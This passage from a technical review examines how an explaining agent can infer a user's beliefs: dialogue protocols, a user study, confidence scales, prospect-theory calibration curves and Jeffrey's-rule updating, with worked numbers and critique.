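The user still doesn't know that the robot can lift one block off another only if the first block is on the second. A different task would have exposed this. If A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on B, the same user suggests lifting A off C, although A is on B. So what the robot learns about the user depends on which task they discuss, and the user's acceptance of a plan is weak evidence about any action they didn't argue about.

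Dung and Son tested the protocol on 12 standard planning problems, with a program simulating the user. They damaged the simulated user's model in six ways, and the dialogues took between one and seven rounds. The number of rounds was not proportional to the amount to explain, and one dialogue conveyed 41 changes in three rounds. Most of the computing time went into planning, because both sides compute new plans as the dialogue proceeds. One blocks problem took 4,124 seconds, all but 4 of them spent planning. Dialogues with people would probably take more rounds, because the simulated user could always find an optimal plan and name the exact fact that blocked a step, while a person may only say that the plan looks long.

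### Dialectical reconciliation

The protocol of Vasileiou and colleagues, which they call dialectical reconciliation, has four moves:

- **Query**: the user asks for an argument for a statement.
- **Support**: the agent gives one.
- **Refute**: either side gives a counterargument.
- **Understand**: either side acknowledges what the other has said.

The user opens with a query, and then the agent and user take turns. Every later query must concern a premise that the agent has already used. The user may not ask about the same statement twice, and a counterargument must be one that the speaker has not used before. Either side may say "understand" only when it has no other move, and the dialogue ends when the user says it. The dialogue must end eventually because both sides have finite knowledge and cannot repeat themselves. It can still be long. In simulations with knowledge bases of 800,000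 formulas, dialogues averaged between 402 and 556 moves, depending on how much the two sides disagreed.

The agent and the user each have a commitment store, a public record of their moves and arguments, and either can draw on both stores to build a counterargument. In the nine-move worked example, the user's last objection combines a premise of their own with one from the agent's opening argument. The agent has no answer, so it says "understand", and the user then does the same. The dialogue counts as a success even though the objection still stands.

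The dialogue counts as a success because of how the protocol defines success. The user's knowledge base represents what the user thinks the agent knows, so the user can add the agent's premises to it without accepting them. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue that ends is successful, but the proof assumes that the user takes in what the agent has said. The word "understand" is ambiguous for an agent estimating what the user believes about the world, because it may mean "I agree" or "I see why you think so", and the two call for very different probabilities.

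Vasileiou and colleagues also run the same two knowledge bases through older protocols. Under persuasion rules, the agent fails to convince the user and gives up after eight moves. Under information-seeking rules, the user accepts all three of the agent's premises but never gets to mention a belief that contradicts the agent's conclusion. An agent that learned from this trace would conclude that the user agreed with it. The protocol determines which beliefs a user can reveal, and an agent has to allow for this when it treats silence as assent.

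### The study with users

To test the protocol, Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people online, of whom 97 finished. The participants read about Roomie, a household robot that could not connect to the internet, and asked it why. Roomie gave 49 of them a single explanation, which a program had computed on the assumption that they knew only what they had read in the introduction. The other 48 could choose from four ready-made questions and stop when they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the causes of the problem and rated their satisfaction.

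| | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, and the gap in comprehension was very large. Part of that gap may come from the single explanation being unusually poor. Each test question had four possible answers, so guessing at random would have earned an average of 1 point, and the people who received the single explanation scored well below that. They also received less information, so a fairer comparison would include a third group that read all of Roomie's answers as one long message. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so the higher scores of those who asked several may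 partly reflect greater interest. The study is good evidence that people benefit from being able to ask for what a first explanation left out, but it did not test whether an agent can learn a user's beliefs from their questions.

### Recording how confident the user is

Neither protocol records degrees of belief. Under both, a user who is nearly sure that the bridge is open and one who only suspects it would make the same move. To tell them apart, the agent needs a confidence value for each argument. Tang and colleagues (2024) list three ways to obtain one: the user can state a probability, choose a category, or reveal their confidence through their wording.

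A stated probability is the most precise answer, but only if the number means something to the person who gives it. A rating scale requires less of the person. The 2024 scale for the agent's arguments had four levels: low trust (0.2), average trust (0.5), high trust (0.7) and almost complete trust (0.9). Only one level was below the middle, so mild doubt and flat disbelief received the same value. The 2025 paper uses five evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither scale includes 0 or 1. Converting a rating into an argument probability is a separate step with its own assumptions.

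A user can also give an argument a low rating for reasons other than disbelief. According to the 2024 paper, trust in an argument depends on how relevant, logical and clear it seems, and on how well it fits what the person already believes. For example, a user may give A1 a low rating because the robot expressed it badly.

For the user's own arguments, the 2024 method relies on wording. It sorts phrases into five levels:

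| Level | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | 0.9 | "I am certain that" |
| Moderate certainty | 0.7 | "It's quite likely that" |
| Neutral | 0.5 | "It could be the case that" |
| Moderate uncertainty | 0.3 | "It's questionable whether" |
| High uncertainty | 0.1 | "It's hard to say for sure" |

This spares the user a second question, but the bottom of the table looks wrong because it treats uncertainty about a statement as belief that it is false. Someone who finds it hard to say for sure whether the notice is genuine is usually undecided, which would be a probability of about 0.5, while 0.1 means they are fairly confident it is not genuine. It would be safer to reserve low values for phrases such as "I doubt that" and to let the user correct the number the agent inferred. Tang and colleagues themselves suggest combining automatic estimates with adjustments by the user.

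### Menus and free text

In the studies behind both papers, participants chose from ready-made counterarguments instead of writing their own. The 2024 study offered five and the 2025 study three, each with a preset confidence level. Giving all participants the same options makes their answers easy to compare, and the designer can translate every option into logic beforehand.

But a menu also loses much of the advantage that a dialogue has over a questionnaire. If no option mentions the notice, the user has to choose the nearest alternative, and the robot will record a reason that the user doesn't hold. An option may also suggest an objection the user hadn't thought of. If each option has a confidence level attached, a user who is only fairly sure that the bridge has reopened must either overstate their confidence by choosing "I am certain that the bridge has reopened" or choose a different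 argument. The trace then records a confidence level set by the designer rather than the user's own.

Asking for the argument and the confidence separately would solve that last problem but require one more click. A "none of these" option, followed by a text box, would at least reveal that the agent's menu is incomplete. Free text lets users give their own reasons, but it requires a way to translate their words into logic. Tang and colleagues leave this to future work.

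### Finding the premise that the user doubts

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate rating of a whole argument does not show which premise the user doubts. For an argument of the same form as A1, we can use basic probability theory to calculate exactly how much information is missing.

Because a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, at least one of A1's two premises is true in every world. Adding their probabilities counts every world once and the worlds where both hold twice, which gives

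$$P(c) + P(c \to d) = 1 + P(A_1)$$

If the argument probability of A1 is 0.2, the probabilities of its two premises add up to 1.2, but the rating doesn't determine how that sum is divided. One user might give the closure 0.25 and the conditional 0.95, while another might give them 0.9 and 0.3. The robot should show the first user evidence that the bridge is closed. The same evidence would waste the second user's time, because that user wants to know why a closure makes this particular detour the best route.

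With no further information, the robot's starting distribution determines how the 1.2 is divided between the closure and the conditional. If all eight worlds start out equally likely and A1 then receives 0.2, the closure comes out at 0.47 and the conditional at 0.73. This split comes entirely from the uniform start, although it could be mistaken for a finding about the user.

One follow-up question settles the matter. If the user says that the closure has a probability of 0.9, the conditional must have a probability of 0.3. The robot should ask about the closure rather than the conditional, because people may not interpret "if" as a material conditional. When asked how likely it is that the detour is best if the bridge is closed, many people will imagine the bridge closed and estimate the probability that the detour is best. For this user, that conditional probability is 0.2/0.9, or about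 0.22, instead of 0.3. Arguments with more premises need more questions, so the agent should ask only when the answer could change what it says next.

A protocol's rules can also provide for the follow-up. Henry Prakken's 2006 formal system for persuasion dialogues lets a participant concede one premise of an argument and challenge another. A user can accept that the bridge is closed and ask why that makes the detour best, without giving any numbers.

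### Sorting free text into formal moves

Language models now make it possible to apply such rules to ordinary writing. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform on an adapted version of Prakken's system. People write freely, up to five sentences at a time, and a language model classifies each sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving reasons ("since"), asking a neutral question, conceding, or retracting. The model is also given the two preceding turns, because the same sentence can be a new claim or a reason for an earlier one.

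To choose a model for this job, Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium on 60 sentences that they had labelled by hand. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed cases. Averaged over the six moves, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.62. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with "question". Without the "why" sentences, GPT-4o's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. Leaving out both "why" and "question" sentences gave about 0.75, so a fair number of errors remained among claims, reasons, concessions and retractions. The test was small and newer models may do better, but the component that interpreted the human debaters had these error rates.

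Some of these errors do little harm. If the platform labels a "why" as a neutral question, the reply may restate a claim when the user wanted a reason, but the user can ask again. Errors about concessions are more serious because the labels determine what goes into each side's commitment store, and a debater who concedes the opponent's opening claim loses immediately. Suppose a user says "fine, the bridge is closed, if you say so", and the model misses the sarcasm. The user's commitment store then contains a belief the user does not hold, and the debate may end as a result.

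Even a correct record of concessions does not reliably show what people find convincing. Robinson and colleagues compared the winners under the formal rules with the judgements of 3,234 readers of debate excerpts. The two rankings of the 22 debaters agreed only moderately, and the human debater who came first under the rules came 15th with the readers. The language models also determined whether they themselves had conceded, so the formal ranking partly measures how readily each model conceded.

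To update a distribution over possible worlds, an agent has to translate each sentence into premises and a claim, not just label it. A small translation error can reverse the result. Suppose the user is 90 per cent sure of A2 (there is a notice, so the detour is not best). If the robot translates this correctly and starts from equal probabilities, $w_2$ and $w_6$ rise to 0.45 each, and the probability that the detour is best falls to about 0.07. If the translation drops the word "not", the argument holds in $w_1$ and $w_5$ instead, and the same probability rises to about 0.93. The robot would then conclude that the user agrees with it and stop explaining. If the conversation did continue, the robot would update these wrong figures with each new argument, with no sign that an earlier one had been mistranslated.

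The confidence value doesn't protect against this, because it measures how sure the user is of what they said, and the robot has recorded something else. As a simple safeguard, the robot can restate the argument before using it: "You think the detour is unnecessary because of the notice. Is that right?" This adds a turn to the conversation, which seems worthwhile when the argument would change the estimate as much as this one does.

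## Turning stated confidence into a probability

Suppose the robot asks how much the user trusts A1 (the bridge is closed, so the detour is best), and the user ticks "high", which the scale records as 0.7. To update its human model, the robot needs an argument probability, the probability the user gives to A1's premises. Tang and colleagues treat the stated number as a distorted version of this probability. Rather than using 0.7 directly, they correct it with a curve from prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between gambles. Depending on one setting of the curve, 0.7 becomes 0.72 or 0.99.

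### How people weigh the chances in a gamble

In classical decision theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory replaces the probability with a decision weight, which is how much a stated chance counts in the person's choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. Each student chose between a gamble, such as a 25 per cent chance of $150 and a 75 per cent chance of $50, and a series of sure amounts. The amount at which a student switched between the gamble and the sure payment showed what the gamble was worth to them in cash.

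The median value of a 5 per cent chance to win $100, and otherwise nothing, was $14. A 50 per cent chance was worth $36 and a 95 per cent chance $78. Someone who took the chances at face value and cared equally about every dollar would have valued the three gambles at $5, $50 and $95. Tversky and Kahneman described the pattern with a probability weighting function:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

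When $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the curve raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. The median estimate of $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which prospect theory treats separately. With $\gamma = 0.61$, probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 have weights of 0.13, 0.42 and 0.79, respectively.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity. A change in probability matters more to people near certainty or impossibility, so going from 0.9 to 1 affects a choice more than going from 0.6 to 0.7. The effect also appears when stakes are large. In an experiment they cite, students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income, and on average they still valued a 5 per cent chance at three times its expected value.

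### Running the curve backwards

In the 2024 method of Tang and colleagues, the user's stated trust $\tau(A)$ takes the place of the decision weight, and the argument probability $p(A)$ takes the place of the chance on the screen:

$$\tau(A) = w\bigl(p(A)\bigr)$$

Tversky and Kahneman knew the chance and estimated the weight. The robot has the reverse problem, because it observes $\tau$ and has to find $p$. No simple formula gives the answer for every $\gamma$, so Tang and colleagues use the Newton–Raphson method, which improves a guess step by step:

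$$p_{\text{new}} = p - \frac{w(p) - \tau}{w'(p)}$$

Here $w'(p)$ is the slope of the curve at the current guess. In the paper's example, the user states a trust of 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.85. Starting from a guess of 0.6, the curve gives a weight of 0.575, which is 0.025 too low. The slope there is about 0.85, so the next guess is 0.6 + 0.025/0.85, or about 0.629. The curve gives 0.629 a weight of 0.600, so one step is enough. The paper prints the result as 0.62, but it should round to 0.63, since a probability of 0.62 would have a weight of only 0.592.

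The error makes little difference, whereas the choice of $\gamma$ makes a great deal. These are some of the values that Tang and colleagues computed for the four trust levels in their study:

| Stated trust | $\gamma = 0.4$ | $\gamma = 0.6$ | $\gamma = 0.7$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost complete (0.9) | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.922 |
| High (0.7) | 0.990 | 0.898 | 0.826 | 0.724 |
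| Average (0.5) | 0.937 | 0.657 | 0.566 | 0.504 |
| Low (0.2) | 0.150 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.178 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the correction is slight, but at 0.4 the robot treats average trust as near certainty. The top two results in that column, 1.000 and 0.990, also fall outside the range where the curve is well supported. Tversky and Kahneman found that it fitted their data reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them.

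The row for average trust shows a bias that occurs whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. The curve gives an even chance a weight of less than 0.5, so the inverse turns a rating of 0.5 into a probability above 0.5. That suits gambles, since all 25 students gave an even chance a weight below 0.5. But when a robot explains itself, a lukewarm response to its argument always counts as leaning towards agreement, so the robot may stop explaining too early.

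The same bias can produce probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose the user gives a rating of 0.5 to both "there is a reopening notice" and "there is no reopening notice". With $\gamma = 0.61$, each rating becomes about 0.645, for a total of 1.29, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1 in any distribution over possible worlds. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, decision weights can add up to something other than 1, but only for gambles that mix gains and losses. With their median estimates, an even chance has a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, for a total of 0.87.

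### Very small values of gamma

Tang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9, although their table of converted trust levels starts at 0.4. Below about 0.28, the curve has another problem, which is that it no longer rises all the way from 0 to 1. This follows from its slope. If $x$ stands for the odds $p/(1-p)$, the slope has the same sign as

$$\gamma + x - (1-\gamma)\,x^{\gamma}$$

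For $\gamma$ above roughly 0.279, this expression is positive for all odds, and each weight corresponds to exactly one probability. Below that value, it is negative over part of the range, where the weight falls as the probability rises. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.082, but 0.5 has a weight of only 0.054. A stated trust of 0.06 could then stand for a probability of about 0.000007, 0.08 or 0.66. Newton–Raphson would at best find one of these, depending on the starting guess, and would not reveal that the others exist.

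This ambiguity did not affect the 2024 study. At $\gamma = 0.2$, it arises only for trust values between about 0.053 and 0.082, and the lowest value on the study's scale was 0.2. However, small settings of $\gamma$ distort that lowest value, which represents low trust. It corresponds to a probability of 0.150 at $\gamma = 0.4$, but to about 0.75 at 0.3, about 0.99 at 0.2, and more than 0.9999999 at 0.1. At any of the last three settings, a robot would treat a user who distrusts its argument as convinced by it.

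Nothing in the research on gambles supports using such low values for a typical person. Tversky and Kahneman report the medians of 0.61 and 0.69, as well as a mean estimate of 0.56 that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho obtained from several other studies. A designer who keeps this curve should probably exclude values below 0.4 and be wary of 0.4 itself.

### Persona's two-parameter curve

For Persona, Tang and colleagues replaced the 1992 formula with one that has two parameters and an exact inverse. They write the confidence value as $\sigma$:

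$$\sigma = \begin{cases} s + (1-s)(2p-1)^r & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ s - s\,(1-2p)^r & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $s$, between 0 and 1, is the confidence a person states when their probability is 0.5. Someone with an $s$ of 0.3 is undecided when they say 0.3, so any rating above 0.3 expresses belief. The parameter $r$, which is at least 1, sets how tightly the stated values cluster around $s$. With $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the curve is a straight line and leaves every rating unchanged. Larger values of $r$ flatten the middle of the curve, so a person must be nearly certain before they state a confidence far from $s$.

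To recover the probability, the robot uses

$$p = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\dfrac{s-\sigma}{s}\right)^{1/r} & \text{if } \sigma \le s \\[2ex] \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\dfrac{\sigma-s}{1-s}\right)^{1/r} & \text{if } \sigma > s \end{cases}$$

In the paper's example, the user states a confidence of 0.6, with $s = 0.5$ and $r = 1.5$. The confidence is above $s$, so the second line applies. The fraction is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and raising it to the power 1/1.5 gives 0.34. Adding half of that, 0.17, to 0.5 gives an argument probability of 0.67.

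A lower $s$ can change how the robot interprets a rating in the middle of the scale. For a user with $s = 0.3$ and $r = 3$, a confidence of 0.5 gives a fraction of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Its cube root is 0.66, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.66/2 = 0.83, and the robot treats this user as accepting the argument.

Unlike the 2024 curve, this one can also interpret an average rating as doubt, because $s$ may be above 0.5. When $s$ is exactly 0.5, it also treats a statement and its negation consistently, since ratings of 0.3 and 0.7 always produce probabilities that add up to 1. The drawback is that the result can depend heavily on small changes in $s$. The following figures show what the inverse makes of a confidence of 0.5:

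| | $r = 1$ | $r = 3$ | $r = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.4$ | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| $s = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $s = 0.6$ | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Tang and colleagues let $s$ range from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and $r$ from 1 to 8 in whole numbers. With $r = 8$, changing $s$ by 0.2 is enough to move the same answer from firm belief to firm disbelief.

High values of $r$ also make it hard to represent an undecided user. The inverse is vertical at $s$, so ratings just above and just below $s$ lead to very different probabilities. With $s = 0.4$ and $r = 3$, a rating of 0.3 becomes 0.19 and a rating of 0.5 becomes 0.78. Persona's five-point scale has no level between 0.3 and 0.5, so this user cannot tell the robot that they are undecided.

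### Whose arguments pass through the curve

The 2024 method applies the curve only to the agent's arguments and takes the probability of a user's own argument directly from the user's wording. With $\gamma = 0.7$, an agent's argument that the user trusts at 0.7 gets a probability of 0.826, while a user's own argument that they call "quite likely" gets 0.7. Tang and colleagues justify the curve by citing general biases in how people perceive probabilities, but such biases would presumably also affect what people say about their own arguments. A designer might defend the difference by arguing that rating someone else's argument is a different task from expressing a view, but they would need evidence about the two tasks.

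Persona is less clear about whose confidence values to transform. Its worked example applies the curve to the agent's argument but leaves the user's argument at its stated value of 0.9. In the experiment, Tang and colleagues transformed the confidence values in the dialogue trace, which includes arguments from both sides. With the example's settings, the curve would raise the user's 0.9 to 0.93, and the difference grows with $r$.

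Transforming both sides is more consistent, but the designer preset the confidence levels of the counterarguments on the menu, so there the curve corrects numbers that a user's psychological bias can't have distorted. The correction makes more sense for the ratings of the agent's arguments, which participants chose themselves.

### A weight is not a report of belief

All of this assumes that a curve for gambles also describes what people say about their beliefs, which the experiment behind the curve does not show. The students saw the chance of winning on the screen, so a student who valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14 would still have said the chance was 5 per cent if asked. Tversky and Kahneman stress that they derived the cash values from choices and did not ask for them directly. Their weights describe how much a known chance influences a decision, not how likely a person thinks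 something is.

Weber (1994) notes in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that methods for helping people with risky decisions usually assess the value of outcomes and the belief in their likelihood as two independent tasks, and argues from several areas of psychology that this is too simple. This gives some reason to expect that things other than evidence influence stated confidence. For example, a user who will miss a train if the delivery is late might well judge the closure of the bridge differently from one who has all afternoon. If the stakes affect the rating, the correction should depend on them too, but neither of the two curves takes them into account.

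The borrowing also lacks a baseline for measuring the distortion. In a gamble, the experimenter can compare the weight with the true chance, but there is no such figure when the user rates A1. The bridge is either closed or open, and the robot uses the rating to estimate what the user believes, which is already a subjective probability. The 2024 paper nevertheless calls $p(A)$ the "objective probability". The Persona paper calls it "actual", in quotation marks, but also defines it as how likely the user thinks the argument is to be true. The equation therefore relates the probability the user privately holds to the one they state.

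The robot therefore cannot tell from the rating alone how distorted it is. With $r = 3$, a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.83 if $s$ is 0.3, 0.5 if $s$ is 0.5, and 0.17 if $s$ is 0.7. To choose among these, the robot needs other evidence of what the user thinks. Tang and colleagues use the order in which participants ranked several perspectives.

The curve may fit such evidence for reasons other than the bias that prospect theory describes. For example, a user who dislikes the ends of rating scales might tick 0.7 when they are about 95 per cent sure of something and 0.3 when they are about 95 per cent sure that it is false. Persona can describe this user very well with $s = 0.5$ and $r = 8$, which turn the two ratings into 0.95 and 0.05. Yet the user has no trouble with probabilities and has only used the scale in an unhelpful way.

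The cause matters when the robot uses the curve in a new setting. A habit of avoiding the ends of a five-point scale may disappear when the user moves a slider or answers in words. A bias in weighing probabilities might persist across formats but still vary with the subject. Tversky and Kahneman mention evidence that people prefer to bet on events in their own area of expertise over chance devices with matched probabilities, and conclude that different domains call for different weighting functions. A curve learned from a conversation about an event venue may therefore be wrong for one about roads, whatever the cause of its shape.

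### The curve as a calibration map

A designer can accept these objections and still use the curve, treating prospect theory only as the source of its shape. The robot needs some function that turns a user's ratings into probabilities. Persona's is convenient because it rises with the rating and has only two parameters, one for where the user places the midpoint and one for how much of the scale they use. Its value would then depend on whether it improves the robot's estimates.

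This is a reasonable defence, but it means the curve has to be compared with every other calibration map, meaning any function that corrects stated confidence. Another problem is that calibration usually compares confidence with the truth, which is the wrong standard for a human model. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives rain a probability of 0.7. But if users who are 90 per cent sure that a bridge is open are right only half the time, a map fitted to the truth would lower 0.9 to 0.5. The robot would then treat a confident user as undecided and overlook the belief it has to address.

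The 2024 paper has the same ambiguity. Tang and colleagues say their update assumes well-calibrated and consistent trust values and probabilities from the user, yet they use the weighting function because they expect people's perception of probability to be biased. Both statements can hold only if "calibrated" refers to the values after the correction, or means that the same stated number always stands for the same belief.

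With the user's belief as the target, several familiar methods are still available. A common one draws a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}$$

Like Persona's curve, the log-odds map has two parameters. Changing $a$ shifts all the probabilities up or down, and increasing $b$ pushes them away from the middle. With $a = 0$ and $b = 2.2$, a confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.87, the same result as Persona gives with $s = 0.5$ and $r = 3$. The two methods differ near the midpoint, where a confidence of 0.51 becomes 0.52 on the log-odds scale but 0.64 under Persona. For a slider, where the user can stop at any value, the smoother map seems clearly preferable, because moving from 0.50 to 0.51 doesn't reflect such a large change in belief.

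With a five-point scale, the robot needs only five probabilities, one for each rating. It could estimate them separately instead of fitting a curve, requiring only that a higher rating never gets a lower probability. This makes no other assumption about the curve's shape, such as that users distort high and low ratings in a related way. However, it needs more data because it has five unknowns instead of two. A designer with records from hundreds of users could estimate one table for all users and adjust it for an individual later.

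A personal map needs a fair number of answers from the user. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their first and second answers averaged 0.55. People rating arguments in a short conversation are unlikely to be more consistent than students who spent three hours on controlled choices. With only a few ratings, the robot could easily mistake a careless one for a lasting habit.

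Asking users how confident they are in events whose chances they know would directly test the prospect-theory interpretation. For example, the robot could ask how confident the user is that a fair die will not land on six, which has a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. If the user ticks the level nearest to 0.83 and does equally well with other known chances, their use of numbers needs no correction. If the same user's ratings of arguments still needed adjusting, there would have to be another cause, such as the user taking "trust" to mean trust in the robot. Neither of the two studies included such questions.

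## Updating the distribution after each argument

Once the robot has turned the user's rating of A1 into an argument probability, it has to change the probabilities of the eight possible worlds to match. Tang and colleagues use the same rule for this in both papers. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that the agent's estimate gave to an argument $A$ before the rating, and let $q$ be the argument probability that comes from the rating. The new probability of a world $\omega$ is

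$$P'(\omega) = \begin{cases} q \cdot \dfrac{P(\omega)}{P(A)} & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } \omega \\[2ex] (1-q) \cdot \dfrac{P(\omega)}{1-P(A)} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The agent divides the worlds into those where the argument holds and those where it doesn't. It then multiplies every probability in a group by the same factor, chosen so that the first group sums to $q$ and the second to $1-q$. The ratio between the probabilities of any two worlds in the same group therefore stays the same.

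Suppose the user states a confidence of 0.6 in A1 (the bridge is closed, so the detour is best). Persona's curve, with the settings of the earlier example, converts this to 0.671. A1 holds in $w_1$ and $w_3$, which rise from 0.125 to 0.336 each. The other six worlds share the remaining 0.329 and fall to 0.055 each. The detour is best in $w_1$, $w_3$, $w_5$ and $w_7$, so the probability of $d$ rises from 0.5 to 0.78.

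### Jeffrey's rule

Tang and colleagues call this a Bayesian update, but it differs from ordinary Bayesian conditioning, in which an agent becomes certain of a fact and drops every world where the fact is false. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, for evidence that changes a probability without making anything certain (*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) gives a short account). His standard example was a look at something by candlelight. For any statement $X$, Jeffrey's rule is

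$$P'(X) = q \cdot P(X \mid A) + (1-q) \cdot P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Here $\neg A$ means that the argument does not hold. Applying the rule to a single world gives the formula that Tang and colleagues use. When $q$ is 1, the second term disappears and the rule becomes ordinary conditioning. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, note that of all the distributions that give $A$ the probability $q$, Jeffrey's rule selects the one closest to the old distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

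The rule sets the argument's probability to $q$, whatever it was before. This raises the probability of the worlds consistent with the argument only when $q$ is higher than $P(A)$, although the 2024 paper describes the update as raising them. The uniform starting distribution gives A1 a probability of 0.25. If the user doubts A1 and the rating is 0.3, the update raises the probability of A1 to 0.3 and that of $d$ to 0.53. The robot would then count a sceptical answer as slight progress, because its starting estimate for A1 was even lower.

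Jeffrey's rule also assumes that the observation changed the degree of belief in $A$, but not the degree of belief in anything else given $A$ or given its negation (*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, 2013). Ratings of arguments can easily break this assumption. A user may rate A1 low because they have seen the reopening notice, which makes the rating indirect evidence about the notice. But in the uniform distribution, the notice exists in half of the worlds where A1 holds and in half of the others, so the probability of $o$ stays at 0.5 after any rating of A1. The robot can only learn about the notice if the user mentions it or the robot asks.

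### The order of the arguments

The user now replies with A2 (there is a notice, so the detour is not best), and the robot gives A2 an argument probability of 0.9. The table shows the updated distribution, and what it would have been if the user had put forward A2 before rating A1.

| | $w_1$, $w_3$ (A1 holds), each | $w_2$, $w_6$ (A2 holds), each | Other four worlds, each | $P(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
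| Start | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| A1 at 0.671 | 0.336 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.78 |
| then A2 at 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.450 | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| *Reverse order:* A2 at 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.450 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| then A1 at 0.671 | 0.336 | 0.153 | 0.006 | 0.68 |

Depending on the order in which it processes the same two reports, the robot concludes either that the user almost certainly rejects the detour or that the user probably accepts it. The probabilities of two arguments that attack each other cannot add up to more than 1, but the reported probabilities add up to 1.571, so no distribution over possible worlds can match both reports. The update rule always matches the later one, so raising the probability of A2 to 0.9 cuts that of A1 from 0.671 to 0.075.

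The order can matter even when the reports are compatible. Suppose the first report sets the probability of A1 to 0.3 and the second sets that of A2 to 0.4. The second update scales down the probability of every world without A2, including the worlds with A1, so A1 ends up at 0.235. In the reverse order, A1 ends up at 0.3 and A2 at 0.35. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* points out that the order may matter whenever the two statements depend on each other, and arguments that attack each other always do.

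If the reports are compatible, the robot can apply both in a single step, because Jeffrey's rule works for any number of groups that do not overlap. *AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics* (2025) gives the general formula. The robot sorts the worlds into three groups, where A1 holds, where A2 holds and where neither does, and sets their probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This preserves both reported probabilities and gives $d$ a probability of 0.45, whichever report came first. The method does not work for reports of 0.671 and 0.9, because the third group would need a negative probability.

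In both studies by Tang and her co-authors, participants ranked the perspectives at the end of each round, just after choosing a counterargument. The last update before each ranking therefore usually used the counterargument's preset confidence level, which outweighed the participant's own rating of the agent's argument when the two conflicted.

### Repeated reports, lost evidence and zero probabilities

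If the user rates A1 at 0.671 more than once, the later ratings don't change the distribution, because the argument already has that probability. This is sensible if the user is only repeating themselves, but it also means that the robot cannot become more confident in its estimate by asking again.

If the user later gives A1 a different rating, the first rating no longer has any effect. Evidence about other arguments survives in a weaker form. For example, if one user rates A1 at 0.671 and another rates it at 0.2, the robot's estimates of $d$ for them are 0.78 and 0.47 before A2 comes up. After both rate A2 at 0.9, the estimates are 0.088 and 0.064, so the robot treats the two users almost alike. The difference can return because the rule preserves the proportions among the worlds outside A2. If the first user later learns that the notice was fake and lowers A2 to 0.1, the probability of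 those worlds grows by a factor of nine and A1 returns to 0.68.

This recovery is impossible once a probability reaches zero. If the robot sets A1 to exactly 1, then $w_2$ and $w_6$ go to 0, and the rule divides zero by zero when the user puts forward A2. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) notes that ordinary conditioning has the same problem. The 2024 paper's table of converted trust levels prints 1.000 for almost complete trust when $\gamma$ is 0.4 or 0.5, although the curve gives about 0.9996 and 0.997. An agent that used the printed values would fail at the user's first counterargument. Persona avoids this because its curve returns 0 or 1 only for a confidence of 0 or 1, and its scale includes neither. But an agent that keeps only a shortlist of plausible worlds can still run into the problem if an argument holds in none of them.

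### When the latest report should win

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares Jeffrey's rule with a method by Judea Pearl. In one example, one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 5 per cent of people who don't. Someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80 per cent sure it was positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12 per cent probability of disease, and Pearl's method gives 3 per cent.

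The gap comes from two readings of "80 per cent sure". Jeffrey's rule treats it as the final probability of a positive result, with all other information already included. Pearl's method treats it as new evidence and combines it with the base rate of positive results, about 6 per cent, which gives a probability of about 20 per cent. Jacobs calls the first approach correction and the second improvement, but admits that these labels give only vague guidance.

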